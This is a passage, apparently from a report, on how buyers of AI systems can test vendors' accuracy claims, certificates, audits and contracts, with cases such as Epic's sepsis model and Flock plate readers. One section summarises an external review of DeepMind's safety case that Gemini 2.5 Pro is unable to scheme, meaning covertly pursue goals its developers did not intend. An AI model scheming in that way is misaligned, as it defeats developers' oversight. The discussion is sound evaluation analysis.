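Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has not yet had a complete blood count. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from that period. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the hour and had no blood count, because these patients had no usable score. This removed 9.8 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1 per cent at Michigan.

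The exclusion is defensible for judging the model, because someone who arrives with obvious sepsis needs a doctor more than a prediction. But the excluded patients should be counted when judging how well a hospital is protected. Michigan's model caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there. A hospital that takes longer to draw blood or run the test will have more patients excluded, and the vendor's AUROC would not show this.

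The definition of sepsis misses other patients. Hospital records show a suspected infection only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated counts as not having had it. The alerts may also affect the count, because a nurse who sees one may ask for a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help to classify the patient as a confirmed case. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 replaced version 1, which is some reassurance, but staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1.

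### Counting patients or counting predictions

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a week receives several hundred. An evaluator can check whether the model ever flagged the patient before sepsis began, or whether each score was right at the time. Tuttle and colleagues checked both using the same data, from 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area.

The first analysis used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The second analysis covered every hour of each stay and tested whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to 4 per cent, or about 24 false alarms for every true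 one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient overstates the model's accuracy. It leaves out false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also mostly leave quickly (half of them within five hours), so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them. Counting by prediction has drawbacks too, because the result depends on how far ahead the evaluator looks. At the four health systems, Wong and colleagues looked 12 hours ahead and found that staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Over the whole stay, the number was 4 to 8.

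A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch closely can reasonably count patients. A hospital that plans to interrupt a nurse with every alert needs to count alerts, because it can't work out the number of interruptions from the number of patients.

Many hospitals silence further alerts for several hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because an early false alarm often silenced a later, correct alert. This loss comes entirely from how a hospital sets up the software, so the vendor could not have included it in its figure.

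### Hospitals unlike the ones in the studies

The Boston hospitals used the standard version of the model, without local tuning, and its patient-level AUROC of 0.86 still matched Epic's claim. But the AUROC fell from 0.87 for patients under 34 to 0.75 for those over 69. The model flagged almost a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. A hospital in a retirement area could buy the same product, with the same figure in its documentation, and get a much worse result.

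All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned version 2 on their own records, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that skips this step. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends using at least 35,000 past visits for tuning. A small rural hospital might need years to accumulate that many, and small hospitals are among those least likely to test their models.

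Good results for version 2 are also not evidence that version 1 works well. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. At the four health systems, only 7 to 14 per cent of version 1's alerts were correct at 60 per cent sensitivity. A hospital director who reads that "the Epic sepsis model" has passed an independent test needs to find out which version the hospital runs.

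### Workado's text detector

A vendor's accuracy figure can be useless to a buyer whose cases differ in kind from those the system was built for. Workado, a US company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content. Guessing would be about as accurate if the test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts.

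Workado had told customers that it developed its detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. A university checking student essays might therefore have had better results than a publisher checking blog posts, but the FTC gives no accuracy figure for academic text. Workado settled, so the allegations never went to trial. The FTC's proposed order would bar the company from advertising how well its detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

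A buyer could have found the gap between 98 and 53 per cent accuracy in an afternoon by testing the tool on fifty texts it knew its own staff had written and fifty it had generated with a chatbot.

### Licence plates in Roseville

Flock Safety sells cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars and compare them with a "hotlist" of vehicles police are looking for. The Roseville Police Department, in California, has published a count of the alerts it received about stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to felonies. Of 1,427 alerts, 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026).

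The misreads make up 71 per cent of the alerts, which gives a positive predictive value of 29 per cent, slightly better than that of the sepsis model in Oregon. The 71 per cent is a share of alerts, not of all the licence plates read, and cameras read a great many plates that trigger no alert. Because stolen cars are rare, a few misreads that happen to match the hotlist can outnumber the genuine finds.

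Flock replied that its cameras read more than 96 per cent of characters correctly in optimal conditions, and that Roseville's conditions were not optimal. The city used older hardware, mounted higher and further from the traffic than Flock recommends, and photographed only the backs of cars to avoid capturing drivers' faces. Flock also said that performance had improved a lot since 2024. Roseville has not confirmed this, and Davis Vanguard reports that in one week of April 2025, 16 of 17 flagged plates were wrong.

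The explanation about the cameras is plausible, and it supports the case for measuring locally. Roseville had a good reason to photograph only the backs of cars, but it could not have predicted from a figure measured under optimal conditions how that choice would affect accuracy. Flock may have been able to warn the city, though. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* (2026) describes installation as part of the subscription, so the company presumably knew how high its cameras were.

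The 96 per cent also refers to characters, while the police need whole plates. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by a public relations firm, calculates the equivalent for a seven-character plate. If errors in each character are independent, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.96 to the seventh power, or about 75 per cent. The true share of correct plates is probably higher, because real errors tend to cluster when a plate is muddy or badly lit. According to Red Banyan, Flock has said in litigation that its cameras capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately. That is compatible with "more than 96 per cent" of characters, but a police department could not forecast its false alerts from either number.

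Flock's website uses a third measure, saying that only nine of every million alerts sent to police are flagged as inaccurate. The trade magazine Security Management could not verify this. At that rate, Roseville's 1,427 alerts would contain about 0.01 errors, but the police counted 1,011. Both figures could be true if officers who spot a misread usually dismiss it without telling Flock. In that case, the website's figure measures how often customers report errors through a particular channel.

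None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because the department requires staff to compare the photograph with the hotlist and officers to confirm the plate by eye. In Sherwood, Arkansas, a misread plate in February 2026 led officers to detain a couple at gunpoint while their baby sat in the car, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute is suing over the use of plate readers.

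In its guide, Flock advises police departments to test each system on real roads, by day and night and in bad weather, and to record how accurately it reads plates. This is good advice, and unusual in a vendor's marketing, but its list of measurements leaves out the share of alerts that are correct, which was the problem in Roseville.

### When a vendor reports almost no errors

Some vendors claim error rates so low that a buyer could hardly expect to see a single mistake. The rule of three shows how much testing such a claim requires. If someone checks n cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

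If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A hundred clean cases are compatible with an error rate of 3 per cent, and a thousand with 0.3 per cent. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p, where e is about 2.718. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely, and e^(−np) falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3.

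The rule also applies to a buyer's own trials. An office that tries a tool on 50 documents and finds no errors has shown only that the error rate is probably below 6 per cent. For missed cases, n is the number of true cases, not the number of people tested. If a hospital with Michigan's base rate tried a sepsis model on 1,000 patients and the model caught all 41 cases, it might still miss 7 per cent of cases in the long run.

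Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent, or less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the model has made up. By the rule of three, the company would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence. If it found one, it would have had to check about 474,000 in total. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries against patients' records would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

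Even a clean run of that length would prove little unless the checkers could recognise a severe hallucination. The reported rate also depends on how the company defines "severe". A company that counts only hallucinations likely to kill a patient will report a much lower rate than one that counts every wrong dose.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major hospitals in the state were using the company's product, and his office concluded that its advertised error rates were probably inaccurate and might have misled them. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its error rate accurately. No court ruled on the question. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate it.

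## What certificates, audits and contracts establish

When a buyer asks for proof, a vendor usually answers with documents. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on how the vendor protects and handles customers' data. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that the vendor has a management system for AI, meaning policies, assigned duties and regular reviews. A model card or system card is a developer's own description of a model and its test results. A vendor questionnaire records the vendor's answers to the buyer's questions. In a bias audit, an outsider compares how often a system favours different groups of people.

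| Document | Who writes it | Who pays | What the examiner looks at | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Vendor's managers and an accountant | Vendor | Safeguards for systems and data | One date, or several months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | Vendor | Procedures for managing AI | Three years, with yearly checks |
| Model or system card | Developer | Developer | The model's results in chosen tests | Usually the version at release |
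| Questionnaire | Vendor | Vendor and buyer, in staff time | Nothing, unless the buyer asks for evidence | The day of the answers |
| Bias audit (New York City) | Independent auditor | Employer or vendor | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Past data, usable for a year |

### SOC 2 reports

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A control is a safeguard, such as closing an employee's account on the day they leave. The AICPA, the US professional body for accountants, sets the standards, and only a licensed accountant may sign the report. The vendor's managers describe their system and state in writing that the description is fair and that their controls work. The accountant then gives an opinion, according to material published by the US Department of Labor (2022). To test the account-closing control, the accountant might check the dates when 25 employees left against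 the dates when their accounts were closed. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, which the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice puts at six months or more.

In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, explains that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. She stresses that it is not a certification, because examinations differ so much. They can cover any of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A buyer has to read the report to learn which subjects it covers, because two vendors can display the same badge when one's report covers only security and the other's covers all five.

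Processing integrity concerns whether the system processes data completely, correctly and on time by the vendor's own specification. A buyer could easily mistake this for accuracy, but the benefits office's tool could meet the criterion by giving every claim exactly the score the model computes and still miss 40 of every 100 wrong claims. An accountant can also leave other companies the vendor depends on out of the examination, as long as the report discloses this. If the vendor rents its model, the examination may not cover the company that runs it.

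The office can conclude from a well-made Type 2 report that the vendor's safeguards for claimants' data worked during the stated months, apart from any exceptions the accountant lists. This is useful because the office cannot inspect the vendor's servers, but the report provides no evidence about the tool's error rate.

### Reports that arrive too quickly

The vendor chooses and pays the accountant, as companies do for their financial audits. In recent years dozens of software firms have become intermediaries between vendors and accountants. Their tools automatically collect evidence from the vendor's systems, which saves everyone time. But some of these firms promise results within weeks or even hours and refer clients to accountants in their own networks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman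 says in the article that any five reports from such a firm are identical apart from the client's logo. O'Brien and the other critics in the article work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain. Pawlicki makes the more serious allegation that some technology firms draft the reports themselves and have them signed by an accountant who did no examination. She adds that most SOC reports are done properly.

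Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme undergo a peer review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, they may need to select about five examinations and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical across clients, the work does not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A buyer usually holds one report from one vendor, so it cannot make that comparison, but a large organisation could if several of its suppliers used the same accountant.

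In March 2026 an anonymous author writing as DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of producing fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign "certification mills". The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the author as a former client. DeepDelver's *Delve* also alleges that the company hosts web pages listing security measures that nobody had implemented. Several of Delve's customers sell AI products, so their own buyers may have relied on Delve's reports.

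Delve denied the accusations. It attributed the similarity between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Its founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. A day later, one founder apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers free re-audits and a new network of auditors, according to Infinity Compliance's timeline.

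The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, and several customers announced they were leaving. Neither The Tech nor Inc. reported a finding of fraud by a court or regulator. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. Both sides accept that the reports resemble each other, but they disagree about whether anyone did the testing. To settle that, a company buying from one of Delve's customers would have had to contact the accountant and ask who did the work, when, and on what samples, because reading the report more carefully would not have shown it.

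### A certificate for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, addresses AI risk more directly. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibility to named people, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct faults. The vendor hires a certification body, whose auditors read records and interview staff. The certificate may cover only a single product or division, so the buyer needs to check that its stated scope includes the product it wants.

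Suppose two vendors offer the benefits office a tool, and each holds a certificate that covers its tool. One tool catches 90 of every 100 wrong claims and the other catches 60. Each vendor has assessed its risks, recorded its test results and decided, by its own documented criteria, that the results are acceptable. Both can deserve their certificates, because the standard requires a process for making that decision but sets no maximum error rate. The certificates would therefore not help the office choose between the tools.

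An office buying an AI system could use the vendor's certificates and audits to decide what evidence to request. A vendor with a working process should have test records for the version it is selling, and the office can ask to see them. If the vendor cannot produce any, the office has reason to doubt either the process or the audit.

### Model cards and questionnaires

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document giving a particular model's intended uses, its test results and its performance for different groups of people. System cards also cover the safeguards and software around a model. Developers write both kinds of card. Some include results from outside testers, but the developer decides what to publish.

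The main difficulty for the benefits office is that the card may describe something other than the tool it is buying. If the vendor rents a general-purpose model, the card will cover that model's performance on, say, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The vendor then adds instructions, filters, payment data and a threshold, none of which the developer tested. The card is more useful for ruling out unsuitable uses. If the developer warns against using the model for decisions about welfare payments, the office should ask the vendor why it used the model anyway.

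A questionnaire can address the actual product, because the buyer writes the questions. Many organisations use long standard forms, which save effort but tend to invite yes-or-no answers. Nearly any vendor will answer yes to "Do you test your system for accuracy?" The office would learn more by asking for the current version's sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 60, the number of claims in the test, and who determined which claims were wrong. The answers are still unverified claims by the vendor, and they describe the system as it was when the vendor completed the form. But specific answers are easier to test later, and a buyer can write them into the contract.

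### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers certain automated tools that screen people for hiring or promotion. Since 5 July 2023, employers using these tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026). Fines start at $500. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

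The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and continue to use the tool.

A good ratio does not show that the tool chooses well, because a tool that picked candidates at random would tend to get a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. A bias audit would not test for that kind of failure, and it does not cover age either. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A Local Law 144 audit of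 that software would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

The city's rules also let several employers pool their data in one audit of a vendor's tool. Suppose a large employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the tool selects half of each. A small employer has 100 of each, and the tool selects 50 men but only 20 women, so its ratio for women is 0.4. In the pooled data, the tool selects 550 of 1,100 men and 520 of 1,100 women, for a ratio of about 0.95. The small employer could publish that figure without knowing that the tool selects women far less often than men among its own applicants.

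Few employers have published anything under New York City's AI audit law. Ten weeks after it took effect, Fleischer-Black (*NYC AI Audit Law*) could find only five companies' results. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for 391 employers' documents as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports, covering fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

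The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with an embarrassing ratio therefore has an incentive to decide that its tool is exempt. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt, mistaken or evading the law, which is what the title means by "null compliance".

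The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to find the violators. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations were unproven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate, but the gap is large enough to show that the department's checks missed a lot.

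Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department took complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations on its own. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to Langley's summary, employers' duties in June 2026 were the same as in 2023, so the expected change is in enforcement. For now, the absence of a published audit is weak evidence about an employer's tool, and a published audit covers only a narrow question.

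### Tests of a product and evidence about its maker

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the maker's procedures, while a model card mostly covers test results. A review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more careful documents an AI developer has published, shows why a buyer might want both. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini had shown too little of either in tests.

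For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the safety case. They praised DeepMind for publishing it but thought the tests supported less than the company claimed. For example, nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacked the behaviours tested, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

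Barrett and colleagues argue more broadly that even excellent tests are not enough on their own. A test examines one version at one time, so its result doesn't guarantee anything about the next version unless the developer controls and rechecks its changes. The test software may also be faulty, so someone independent needs to verify it. The organisation also needs people who can interpret a bad result and have the authority to delay a release because of it. Aviation, car manufacturing and nuclear power therefore combine product tests with evidence about procedures and the organisation. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite this as a case where poor control over changes caused harm even though the product had been validated earlier.

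The review has limits as a guide for buyers. Barrett and colleagues set out to break DeepMind's argument, and they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They held it to the standard for a decision that might lead to hundreds of deaths. A tool that sorts benefit claims does not need evidence that strong, but the office buying it does need to know that it will receive the version the vendor tested, and a score alone cannot show that. Barrett and colleagues want developers to state the exact version, the setting they assumed and the changes that would invalidate their conclusions, and any buyer could ask a vendor for the same information on a single page.

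A list of faults is also hard to interpret without a list of what the testers tried. SC Media, a security trade publication, points out that if a report has no finding about access to confidential documents, the barrier may have held or nobody may have tested it. SC Media gives no data on how often this happens, but a buyer can tell which is true by asking for the test plan along with the results.

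### What certificates save

Certificates and audits also have strong practical advantages. If each of a vendor's 500 customers spent 40 hours inspecting its security, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, mostly asking the same questions. One competent examiner can do the work once, in more depth, and see records that the vendor would not show to 500 outsiders. Customers with no security specialist, such as a small hospital, benefit most.

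Preparing for an audit can also improve the vendor. To pass an examination of its access controls, a company has to find out who has access, and some will discover that former employees still do. Pawlicki similarly argues that vendors benefit from an honest examination, because a breach would damage their own finances and reputation. Requiring a certificate also sets a minimum standard by excluding vendors that have no procedures at all.

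These benefits are greatest for things that are the same for every customer, such as whether the vendor encrypts its backups. An error rate differs between customers, as it did for Epic's sepsis model, so one examiner cannot measure it for all of them.

### What the contract adds

If an assurance turns out to be wrong, the contract largely determines what the buyer can do about it. Contracts for hosted software commonly include a warranty that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation lists features but gives no error rate, a tool that misses 40 per cent of wrong claims may still meet the warranty. A promise of 99.9 per cent availability limits interruptions to just under nine hours a year, but a tool that is running and giving bad scores counts as available.

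The benefits office could ask the vendor to warrant at least 85 per cent sensitivity on the office's own claims. The vendor could reasonably hesitate, because the result depends partly on claims it has never seen and a threshold that the office sets. A trial on the office's old claims, with a right to cancel if the tool falls short, might suit both sides better. Either way, the office has to measure sensitivity itself, because it needs evidence of a shortfall to enforce the warranty or cancel.

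A liability cap limits what the vendor must pay if things go wrong, typically to the fees for the previous twelve months. Suppose the office pays $200,000 a year and the tool deteriorates as in the earlier example, letting through 40 wrong claims a day instead of 10. If each of the extra 30 costs $400, the office loses $12,000 a day and passes the cap on the seventeenth working day, before it completes its monthly sample of passed claims, which takes twenty working days. The vendor might also owe nothing, if it never promised a particular error rate. A cap is not unreasonable, because a vendor that accepted unlimited losses from every customer would have to charge far more or risk bankruptcy, but it leaves the office with most of the cost when a problem is discovered slowly.

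Some contracts require the vendor to notify the buyer of material changes. How much this protects the buyer depends on who decides what is material, since a small adjustment to the vendor's instructions could alter thousands of scores. An audit right lets the buyer inspect the vendor's records or send an inspector, but the clause may allow the vendor to supply a current SOC 2 report instead. A buyer who invokes the right because it doubts that report would then receive the same report again.

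Contract terms that restrict testing can do more harm than a promise the vendor leaves out. For decades, software makers have used terms of service that may forbid customers to test a system's security, compare it with rival products or publish the results. The best-known kind, the DeWitt clause, bars customers from publishing performance tests. It is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests of database software displeased Oracle in the 1980s. Vendors have some legitimate reasons for these limits, since a careless security test can disrupt other customers and a badly designed comparison can mislead. But if the benefits office found that its tool missed 40 per cent of wrong claims, a ban on publishing results could stop the office from warning its counterpart in the next city, which might be about to buy the same tool.

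## Why buyers accept assurances they cannot check

A vendor knows how its system did in every test it ran, but the buyer knows only what the vendor chose to disclose. Economists call this information asymmetry, and *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of how it can affect a market.

His example is used cars, some good and some bad (the "lemons"). Owners know which kind they have and buyers don't, so both kinds sell at the same price. Suppose owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their car at $10,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. At a lower price, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, and the average car is again worth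 only three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars change hands, even though a buyer would value every car more than its owner does.

The AI market has not collapsed in the way Akerlof's model describes. His buyers protect themselves by assuming average quality, so the model predicts suspicion where many AI buyers show trust. It does explain why a benefits office can't tell a good tool from a poor one, and why vendors may underinvest in testing. When buyers judge a group of products by its average, a seller who improves one product shares the reward with its competitors.

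In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose in such a market. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions about loans, hotel reviews and skin cancer images. For each one, they could rely on themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

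Participants who saw only the systems' names picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance. They learned little over the 30 rounds, even though they found out each time whether the answer was correct. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Other groups also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the lemons had the same high score as the good systems. Even with this partial information, these groups got about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten decisions when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. They showed no clear gain with nine lemons, since only one in four high-scoring systems was good.

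The experiment doesn't show that people always trust AI too much, since a group that could identify a good system with certainty used one for only 58 per cent of decisions. The set of systems also changed every round, so participants couldn't get to know one product the way a deployer can over several years. But few deployers learn after every decision whether it was right, as the participants did.

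### When a check pays for itself

A buyer could find out more by testing the system, but tests cost money. In a simple model, a buyer that looks only at its own finances will check when

p × L × d > C

where p is the probability of a serious fault, L is the loss the buyer itself would bear, d is the chance that the check finds the fault, and C is the cost of checking.

The Digital Medicine Society has published a hypothetical budget for a hospital's sepsis tool, with $150,000 a year for the licence and $180,000 a year for specialist staff. Suppose a thorough check takes four months of that staff time, or $60,000. Suppose also that the tool has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault, and that the check has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. An undetected fault would cause $2 million of harm, of which the hospital would bear $400,000 and patients, their families and insurers would bear the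 rest.

| Whose losses count | Loss from a fault | Expected benefit of checking | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | $400,000 | $32,000 | $60,000 |
| Everyone's | $2,000,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 |

The check is worth far more to society than it costs, but the hospital would lose $28,000 on average by doing it. The hospital would break even only if it bore $750,000 of the harm. If twenty hospitals used the same product with the same fault, one check would be worth $640,000 to them in total. But the hospital that paid for it would have no easy way to charge the other nineteen, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it.

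Under this model, a limited check can still be worth its cost. A quick look at some patient records might cost $4,000 and have a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault, which gives the hospital an expected benefit of $12,000. However, the hospital has to estimate p, the chance of a serious fault, and its main source may be the vendor. If an assurance persuades the hospital that p is 1 per cent, the quick check appears to be worth only $1,200, so the hospital skips it and has no evidence with which to correct its estimate.

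According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and her colleagues suggested that some hospitals may skip evaluation because of cost, underestimated harm, a lack of technical skill, the absence of a financial incentive or a belief that nobody requires it. Each reason fits a term in the model, although the researchers did not measure them. They did find that hospitals with high operating margins evaluated their AI models more often, as one would expect if cost matters.

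The vendor's bill can leave out much of that cost. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that gave a note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user. The health system needed a ten-person team for installation, training and support. Checking for errors would require further work. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes monitoring as a continuing service that needs staff, with weekly reviews at one US health system. A manager who budgets only for the licence may later find that nobody has time to supervise the tool.

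A hospital also benefits from finding a fault only if it can act on it. Natarajan and colleagues warn that the cost of switching can tie a health system to one vendor even when a better product exists. Hospitals can't count on patients to reward them for checking, either. In a survey described in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, validation by the local hospital influenced patients' trust less than validation by the Mayo Clinic or approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. The AI's performance mattered most to patients, but they depend on others to measure it.

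### Tools that arrive inside existing software

Many deployers get AI products from a company that already supplies their software, rather than choosing them separately. In 2024, 80 per cent of US hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their health records software, according to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues' *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). Ninety per cent of hospitals using the market leader's records software used predictive AI, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

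Richwine and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Among hospitals that used AI, those using their records vendor's AI reported about 2.5 more uses, out of a list of 16, than the others, after adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics. Convenience probably explains part of this, because the vendor's tool already has access to the patient's data and appears on a screen that staff use all day.

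When a tool arrives as a new feature in existing software, there may be no tender or new contract, and so no obvious occasion to ask for its error rate. Buyers can also extend their trust in the software to the feature, although a company that stores records reliably may still be poor at predicting sepsis. The survey evidence shows that integration encourages use, but not that it discourages checking. Epic's customers tested their models more often than other vendors' customers did. Integration is also only one way hospitals get AI tools. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85 per cent had tools from outside companies and 61 per cent had tools from their records vendor.

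### Buying what others have bought

A hospital with little evidence of its own may look at what other hospitals use. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike: coercive pressure from the demands of a government or funder, normative pressure from the expectations of a profession, and mimetic pressure to copy one another, especially when they are uncertain. They thought imitation was a more likely explanation for common arrangements than "any concrete evidence that the adopted models enhance efficiency" (quoted in *Public Constitutional AI*, 2024).

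Copying other organisations is often sensible. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) cites research showing that simple rules, such as imitating the majority or the successful, can work better under uncertainty than strategies that need a lot of information. It also distinguishes firms that copy whatever is common from firms that copy whatever visibly works for others. When a hospital adopts an AI tool, other hospitals may see a smooth launch or the hours saved, but they can't easily see the cases the tool misses.

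Copying other buyers is unreliable when a buyer assumes that each of them tested the product. Suppose one hospital evaluates a tool and buys it, and thirty-nine others buy it because the first one did. The next buyer sees forty customers, but only one of them evaluated the tool, perhaps in an older version and on different patients. Hundreds of hospitals adopted version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, and nobody could have inferred from that number that its accuracy was disappointing.

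In the interviews reported in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, clinicians and others favoured tools endorsed by institutions they already trusted, because they assumed those institutions had appraised the tools properly. That assumption may be right, and a buyer can check it by phoning the institution. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) distinguishes blind imitation, in which an organisation adopts a practice without assessing how it will work locally, from informed imitation, in which it assesses the fit first. A hospital practises informed imitation if it asks a similar hospital for the tool's measured sensitivity and false alarms, and then tries the tool on its own records. There is little direct evidence of how many AI buyers do this.

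### A file that protects the purchaser

The people who approve a purchase also have to consider their own position. *Institutionalized Organizations* (John Meyer and Brian Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep those structures loosely connected to daily work. Close inspection would expose the gap, so organisations tend to avoid it and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. *The Audit Society* (Michael Power, 1997) described audit as partly a ritual. Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and their reports can reassure readers while giving them little information about performance.

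At the benefits office, the purchasing manager's file might contain a security report, a certificate, a completed questionnaire and meeting minutes. If the tool fails, the file shows that she followed the procedure, which can protect her career even if the file is poor evidence about the tool. Testing the tool would be riskier for her. If the test showed that the tool misses 40 of every 100 wrong claims, she would have to delay a project that her director had already announced, or sign off on a fault she knew about.

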